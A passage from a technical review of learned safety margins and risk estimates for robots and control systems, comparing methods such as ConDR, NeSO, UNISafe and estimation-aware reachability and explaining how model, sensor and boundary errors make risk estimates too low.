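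The example also shows why the method tolerates some error in the model. The learned margin stays on the safe side under the true dynamics too if r is at most −ε everywhere under the assumed dynamics and the two dynamics never differ by more than ε in the margin's rate of change. The shifted solution can be further below the correct value as the horizon grows. With ε = 0.02, it can be 0.02 too low after one time unit and 2 too low after a hundred. All the published tests used a horizon of one time unit.

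These results require the exact solution, or a residual below the limit everywhere, and a trained network guarantees neither. If the residual r can be as high as δ, the learned margin may be too high by up to δτ, and users have to raise the safety threshold accordingly. The researchers estimated δ from 200,000 random points, using the same conformal method as Lin and Bansal. The estimates ranged from 0.004 to 0.158 on the four test systems, and each bounds the residual at 99 per cent of points with confidence 0.999. The residual could be any size at the remaining one per cent, so, as the paper acknowledges, this is not a formal certificate.

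The comparisons were with plain DeepReach and with the method in *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025), which adds simulated runs to DeepReach's training. At random states, a planner tries many sequences of control actions against an opponent whose actions are chosen using the current network, and the best result becomes a training target. A second set of runs reverses the roles. Teoh and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on wheeled robots, drones and humanoids.

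The table shows how often each system crashed with the learned margin as a safety filter. For each training seed, the researchers used 400 starting states at some distance from danger, but did not check that a safe outcome was possible from every state.

| System | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 4.7% |
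| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Three cars | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor drone | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 5.2% |

ConDR had the fewest crashes on every system. It intervened about as often as the other filters, except on the quadrotor, where it did so in 1.4 per cent of steps, compared with 0.6 per cent for DeepReach.

The two aircraft problems have a reference solution. In the case with six state variables, ConDR classified 0.06 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23 per cent for DeepReach and 1.96 per cent for MADR. In exchange, it classified 0.65 per cent of the safe states as unsafe, about twice DeepReach's rate.

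A filter can miss fewer dangers simply by raising its threshold, so the researchers compared the sizes of the unsafe sets at equal rates of missed danger. With three state variables, ConDR's set was slightly smaller than the others. With six, DeepReach's was as small or slightly smaller, so DeepReach with a shifted threshold would do about as well on this measure. ConDR still had the fewest crashes at every threshold they tried.

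In the same tests, the trained network fell short of the theorem. With six state variables and starting states known to be safe, ConDR's filter still crashed in 2.1 per cent of runs against a simple pursuer and 7.8 per cent against a learned one. An exact margin would have prevented practically all of these crashes.

The researchers also made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed. Crash rates stayed roughly level until the fractional change in speed reached about ε, and then rose. This fits the theorem, although the two numbers have different units and the close match partly depends on the speeds in this example.

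Apart from ConDR's tolerance of ε, every guarantee below assumes that the equation or the simulator describes the real machine correctly.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5 of Wang and colleagues | The error in the risk at every state and time | Small average residual and edge error, and limits on all rates of change | In its own test, a factor of about 10¹⁶ on the worst residual |
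| Horizon bound, as in Gim and colleagues | The error in a probability at every state and time | A proved limit on the worst residual and edge error | The limit can exceed a small risk |
| CARe, by Solanki and colleagues | The error in a worst-case margin at every state and time | A solver that can handle the network's formulas | Hours of computing for 16 neurons and two state variables |
| Sampling test of Lin and Bansal | The share of states that are wrong | Independent samples and a simulated run from each | No information about the worst state |
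| Error limit in *ConDR* | A worst-case margin that is never too high and at most ετ too low | The exact solution of the shifted equation | A trained network is not the exact solution |
| Model tolerance in *ConDR* | A margin that is never too high, despite model errors of up to ε | A residual of −ε or less everywhere | Sampling can't confirm this condition |

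## Judging an estimate when the model may be wrong

If the risk equation describes a real machine wrongly, a network can solve the equation exactly and still badly underestimate the machine's risk. The residual can't reveal this error, because it only measures how well the estimate fits the equation.

### A perfect solution of the wrong equation

Suppose engineers believe that the drifting point moves away from its hazard at speed 1, but its real speed is 0.5. The exact formula gives both the risk they would calculate and the real risk over ten time units:

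| Distance from the hazard | Calculated risk, drift 1 | Real risk, drift 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.359 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.126 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.042 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.000044 | 0.0042 | 95 |

The ratio grows with distance because the calculation starts at the hazard, where the risk is known to be 1, and works outwards. Over a long horizon, each extra unit of distance divides the risk by 7.4 if the drift is 1, but only by 2.7 if it is 0.5. The ratio also grows with the horizon. From distance 3, the calculated risk is too low by a factor of 6 over one time unit, 17 over ten and 20 with no time limit.

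The absolute error falls from 0.22 at distance 1 to 0.004 at distance 5, so a safety filter that intervenes at a risk of 10 per cent would be affected most near the hazard. But a tester who wants fewer than one failure in 10,000 would wrongly approve a start from distance 5.

An error in the assumed noise can matter as much as an error in the drift. If the drift really is 1 but the noise is 20 per cent stronger than assumed, the risk from distance 3 is 0.0153, six times the calculated figure.

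The earlier rule gives the total error as the average sum of local errors along real runs, where each local error is the error in the drift multiplied by the slope of the estimated risk. An error in the drift therefore counts for more where the slope is steeper. For the drifting point, the slope is steepest near the hazard, where operators are least likely to have runs. Suppose the drift falls to 0.5 only within distance 2 of the hazard. The chance of reaching the hazard from distance 3 is then 0.0098 instead of 0.0025, but runs that stay outside distance 2 would still match the model.

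ConDR's tolerance of model errors applies to worst-case margins. For a probability, a similar argument limits the error to the largest drift error times the probability's steepest slope times the horizon. Here the limit is 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10, which is uninformative because an estimate between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1.

### Solving for many possible dynamics

If engineers are unsure of the dynamics, they can calculate the risk under each plausible version of them. Solving the equation separately for each one is slow, so some researchers train one network for a whole family of systems. Wang and colleagues gave PIPE the drift as an extra input. They trained it on simulations with drifts of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, then tested it on five other values between 0.3 and 2. The average error was 0.0070, nearly three times the drifting point's risk from distance 3.

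A single number can't describe a drift that varies arbitrarily with time or position, so Wang, Romagnoli and colleagues (2025) built a network, NeSO, that takes the whole drift function as input. As described in *Neural Spline Operators for Risk Quantification in Stochastic Systems*, it outputs coefficients for *splines*, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, whose weighted sum gives the safety probability at every state and time. Fixing some of the coefficients makes the result match the known values at the edges. Exact formulas give the slopes and curvatures in the risk equation, which makes training faster.

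NeSO was trained on ten random drift functions, each made of one or two sine waves in time, and tested on ten new ones. Its mean absolute error was 0.0089, compared with 0.0283 for a standard network of the same general type without splines. The new functions came from the same family as the training functions, so the test gives little evidence of how NeSO would perform on a drift of a different shape.

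The larger test used seven connected masses on springs, with 14 state variables in all. NeSO had not trained on this particular system, but its estimates differed from those of 10,000 simulated runs by 0.0074 on average. It took 56 seconds, compared with 4,618 for simulation and 2,080 for a conventional equation solver. Training took another 3,999 seconds, so the method saves time over the solver from the second system on. The network never had to solve a 14-dimensional equation, because the system splits mathematically into seven independent parts with two variables each, and the overall safety probability is the product of theirs.

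NeSO makes it cheap to ask how the risk would change under different dynamics. It cannot tell which dynamics the machine has.

### Critics under changed dynamics

Another response is to learn the effect of each action from recorded steps instead of from a model. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, compared the two approaches on a simulated four-legged robot. Their critic predicts whether the robot will avoid a failure, such as a fall, for a set number of steps. One version predicts the next state with the simulator's standard model and rates that state, while the other rates the current state and action directly. They trained both versions on flat ground with varied dynamics, then tested them on uneven ground and with stronger pushes.

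In one run on uneven ground, the model-based version's safety estimate dropped to about 0.5 while its rating of the state that actually followed stayed close to 1, and the filter corrected the robot's actions unnecessarily. Ju and colleagues point out that the same mismatch could also hide a real danger. Across their tests with pushes, the robot succeeded more often with the version that learned directly from recorded actions, but the model-based version did better when random errors in the actions were frequent.

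They also compared their preferred critic with SafeFall, an earlier method of predicting falls. The table shows the results under pushes.

| Measure | Ground | New critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes judged safe | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe episodes judged safe | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes judged unsafe | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Safe episodes judged unsafe | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
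| Steps of warning before failure | Flat | 30 | 12 |
| Steps of warning before failure | Uneven | 25 | 17 |

The new critic missed fewer dangers and gave earlier warnings, but it also raised more false alarms. The share of dangers it missed still doubled on ground it had not trained on. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the reported error rates imply an accuracy above 80 per cent, while the paper reports 62 per cent on flat ground and 58 per cent on uneven ground. The measures therefore cannot all share the same definitions.

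The critic's output is also a poor estimate of the actual probability of failure. To include enough of the rare failures in training, Ju and colleagues filled 80 per cent of each batch with unsafe examples. If 1 per cent of recorded states were unsafe, a critic that fitted those batches perfectly would assign a risk of 80 per cent to a state whose true risk is 1 per cent. The output can still rank states correctly by risk.

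Predicting 25 steps ahead, or half a second, gave the best results. With 50 steps, performance tended to fall, especially under strong pushes on uneven ground. Ju and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and excessive caution.

### Hazards missing from the equation

A model of motion leaves out failures unrelated to motion, such as a snapped cable or a software crash. This omission causes the largest proportional error in states where the model's risk estimate is lowest. Suppose the drifting point also fails suddenly at a rate of 0.001 per time unit, wherever it is. The risk from distance 3 over ten time units rises from 0.0025 to 0.0124, so the original model misses 80 per cent of it. From distance 5, the risk rises from 0.000044 to 0.0100, and the model misses more than 99 per cent.

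Sudden failures happen at rate λ, and each one raises the risk from R to 1. If λ is known, adding λ(1 − R) to the right-hand side of the equation corrects it.

The hazard is hard to discover because it takes about 3,000 runs of one time unit to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a failure at least once. A wrong drift is much easier to notice because every run gives evidence of it. A hundred one-unit runs measure the average drift with a standard error of 0.1, so a real drift of 0.5 would be five standard errors below the assumed 1.

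Sudden failures could still add substantially to the risk even if none occurs in 3,000 runs. At half the rate, 0.0005 per time unit, they would triple the risk from distance 3, yet there would be a 22 per cent chance of seeing none in that many runs.

### Noise, boundaries and policies

The proof that PIPE converges to the true risk requires noise in every direction of the state space. Wang and colleagues consider this a mild condition and suggest reordering the variables if the first one has no noise. Reordering doesn't help with a machine like the earlier pendulum, whose position has no noise of its own.

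The spring test by Wang, Romagnoli and colleagues avoids the problem by applying random pushes of strength 0.2 directly to the positions as well as the speeds. If a designer adds such noise to a real machine's model only to make the equation easier to solve, the answer changes. Over ten time units, that noise alone would give a freely moving position a standard deviation of 0.63.

The equation also needs a precise boundary between safe and unsafe states. For a spill or a collapsing tower, nobody can write that boundary as a formula in positions and speeds. Designers usually train a classifier on images that people or instruments have labelled safe or unsafe. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets the user supply an example image of what to avoid. The filter treats a state as unsafe if its learned representation is close enough to that of the example, using a threshold set on calibration data.

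The hazard's boundary is also an estimate. If the hazard begins half a unit closer to the drifting point than the classifier places it, the risk from an apparent distance of 3 is 0.0067 instead of 0.0025. Solving the equation more accurately would not reduce that error.

Changing the policy after making the estimate has the same effect as using the wrong drift, because the drift includes the controller's actions. If an update makes the controller steer away from the hazard at speed 0.5 instead of 1, the old estimate is wrong by the factors in the first table. Adding a safety filter also changes the policy, usually for the better, but the machine then visits states that the unfiltered controller did not. Ju and colleagues reduce this mismatch by training the controller with the filter on and penalising it for proposing actions that the filter has to correct.

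### States that the sensors misread or miss

The risk equation requires the exact state, but a real machine has only measurements. Suppose a sensor reads the drifting point's distance as 3, and the true distance is normally distributed around that reading with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over the possible distances, the risk over ten time units is 0.0041, compared with 0.0025 at a distance of exactly 3. The average is higher because being closer to the hazard raises the risk more than being farther away by the same amount lowers it.

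*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) builds this uncertainty into the worst-case margin. The method adds the robot's position estimate and its uncertainty to the state. An imaginary opponent then chooses how far each new measurement departs from what the robot expects, up to κ standard deviations. The method also enlarges the obstacle by κ standard deviations of the position error. The resulting filter accounts for both the present uncertainty and how it will change during the manoeuvre.

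They tested the method in three simulations: a vehicle evading a pursuer, a drone passing an obstacle in wind, and a car whose position measurements got worse as it drove away from a beacon. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, with κ = 3. The constant margin is the largest one they tried.

| Test | Filter that trusts the estimate | Filter with a constant margin | Estimation-aware filter |
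|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, low initial uncertainty | 30.4% | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| Pursuit, high initial uncertainty | 24.3% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Drone | 70.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Car | 61.3% | 0% | 0% |

Trusting the estimate was clearly dangerous, but a large constant margin worked just as well as the new filter for the drone and the car. The filter interfered less in both cases. For the car, it was active in 29 per cent of time steps, compared with 49 per cent for the constant margin. In the pursuit test, the filter intervened in at least 91 per cent of runs, partly because Paudel and Borquez had deliberately made the sensors very noisy.

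The theorem guarantees a probability of at least 0.989 that the robot is outside the obstacle at any one moment, but it doesn't give the probability of staying outside for a whole run. If the errors at ten moments were independent, a 1.1 per cent risk at each would give an almost 11 per cent risk of at least one collision. The theorem also assumes that the robot's estimate of the size of its errors is correct. If the errors are twice as large as estimated, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.675.

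That approach works for a quantity the designer knows about and can estimate, but some safety-relevant quantities never enter the model. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this problem in robots that use a *world model*. This network compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. A safety filter can then train on runs that the world model predicts.

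In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that had trained with both an ordinary and an infrared camera succeeded in all 20 trials. A filter with only the ordinary camera failed in 85 per cent of trials, because its images revealed little about the temperature.

A simple accuracy score would have hidden the problem because most images were safe. A classifier using the ordinary camera labelled 87 per cent of images correctly, compared with 97 per cent for infrared. When Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, the scores were 63 and 98 per cent.

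In another experiment, the camera could show a spill but not whether an opaque bottle contained rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. If half of all bottles are full and a certain tilt always empties a full one, the best estimate from the image alone is 0.5. This is correct on average, but the true probability is 1 for a full bottle and 0 for an empty one. With a touch sensor added to the gripper, the model gave an estimate below 0.2 for only one sequence that caused a spill.

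Kim and colleagues found that using the extra sensors only during training made the camera-only wax filter safer, and that calibrating the warning threshold helped with the rice. Both also made the robot more cautious. More training cannot recover information that the latent state has lost. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that if a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, a filter must treat them identically.

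### World models in unfamiliar states

A world model may also have all the relevant information and still predict badly in states outside its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car whose training runs never entered one of two forbidden regions. The model predicted that a car driving into that region would suddenly reappear in a safe place. A safety filter trained on such predictions learns that the region is harmless.

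UNISafe, a method from Seo and colleagues, assumes the worst when the model may be wrong. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state, and if their predictions for an action differ too much, the filter treats the result as a failure. Seo and colleagues set the threshold on familiar runs so that few familiar steps exceed it. This guarantees a limit on false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar step.

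They tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting conditions:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Steps in which the filter acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failures, but the robot still failed in a fifth of its attempts, which is far from safe. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar states.

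UNISafe's networks can share an error, like the five critics that extrapolated in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Because the networks had all learned the original speed, their disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed.

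Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. The recent prediction errors set a radius around the next predicted state, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. In the car test, the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery region, and the filter steered it away from the obstacle.

Another test of the method used a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best competing filter rescued half as many would-be misses as the method did.

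The theoretical guarantee is weak. For ten-second runs with the real robot's settings, it guarantees that in at least three quarters of runs, the prediction error stays within the radius for at least 44 per cent of the steps. This holds only if the runs resemble the calibration runs, and they may not once the filter starts intervening. The method also reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong. It works when a car starts to slide some distance before an obstacle, but not when a cable snaps without warning, because there is no earlier error to detect.

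### Deciding what to do with an estimate

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who has a risk estimate and has to act on it:

1. Vary the drift, the noise, the boundary and any omitted hazards over their plausible ranges, and see which of them change the answer.
2. Compare the model's predictions with short real runs, separately for each region, and narrow the ranges accordingly.
3. Check whether the decision stays the same over everything the data still allow.
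4. If it does, use the number. If it doesn't, add a margin, collect the data that would settle the matter, or decline to give an estimate.

Suppose testers want to estimate the drifting point's risk over ten time units, starting from distance 3. Their model, with a drift of 1 and unit noise, gives a risk of 0.0025. They have 3,000 time units of recordings, in runs of at most one unit each. All the runs stayed above distance 2 because the operators stopped any run that reached it. No run has ended in a sudden failure.

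The estimated risk depends heavily on the drift assumed in the model. It passes 1 per cent when the drift falls below about 0.76 and reaches 4.2 per cent at 0.5.

The recordings give an average drift of 0.95, with no visible difference between distances. The standard error is 0.018, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.914 to 0.986. The assumed drift of 1 is slightly too high, and the testers replace it with 0.914, the cautious end of the interval, which raises the risk to 0.0041. Frequent readings within each run confirm the strength of the noise very precisely, but the accuracy of the drift estimate depends on the total recording time, not on how frequent the readings are.

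The absence of sudden failures limits their rate to about 0.001 per time unit, which could add another percentage point over ten units. That leaves the region within distance 2, where there are no data. The upper limit on the total risk depends on what the testers are willing to assume about it:

| Assumption about the drift within distance 2 | Upper limit on the risk from distance 3 |
|---|---|
| The same as outside | 1.4% |
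| Never towards the hazard | 4.4% |
| None | 17% |

The last row counts every run that reaches distance 2 as a failure. The limits on the drift and on sudden failures hold jointly with at least 92.5 per cent confidence.

If the application can tolerate a risk of 20 per cent, the testers can approve it without knowing anything about the inner region. If the limit is 5 per cent, they need a good physical reason to believe that nothing pulls the point towards the hazard. They should then report 4.4 per cent, which leaves a large margin above the model's 0.25 per cent.

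If the limit is 1 per cent, they need more data of two kinds. To show that sudden failures are rare enough, they need about 5,000 time units without one, from any distance. To check the drift near the hazard, they need runs that start there. Of 100 one-unit runs from distance 1, about 9 would fail if the drift is 1 and about 18 if it is 0.5, so they would want a test rig on which failures do no harm. If full-length runs are possible, a simpler test is 299 runs of ten time units from distance 3. If none failed, that would support the 1 per cent limit without any model.

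The testers should not report the model's risk estimate of 0.000044 from distance 5, because their data support only an upper limit of 0.014, over 300 times as high. Even with a perfect model of the motion, they would need to observe more than half a million time units without a sudden failure to show that the risk is below 0.0001.
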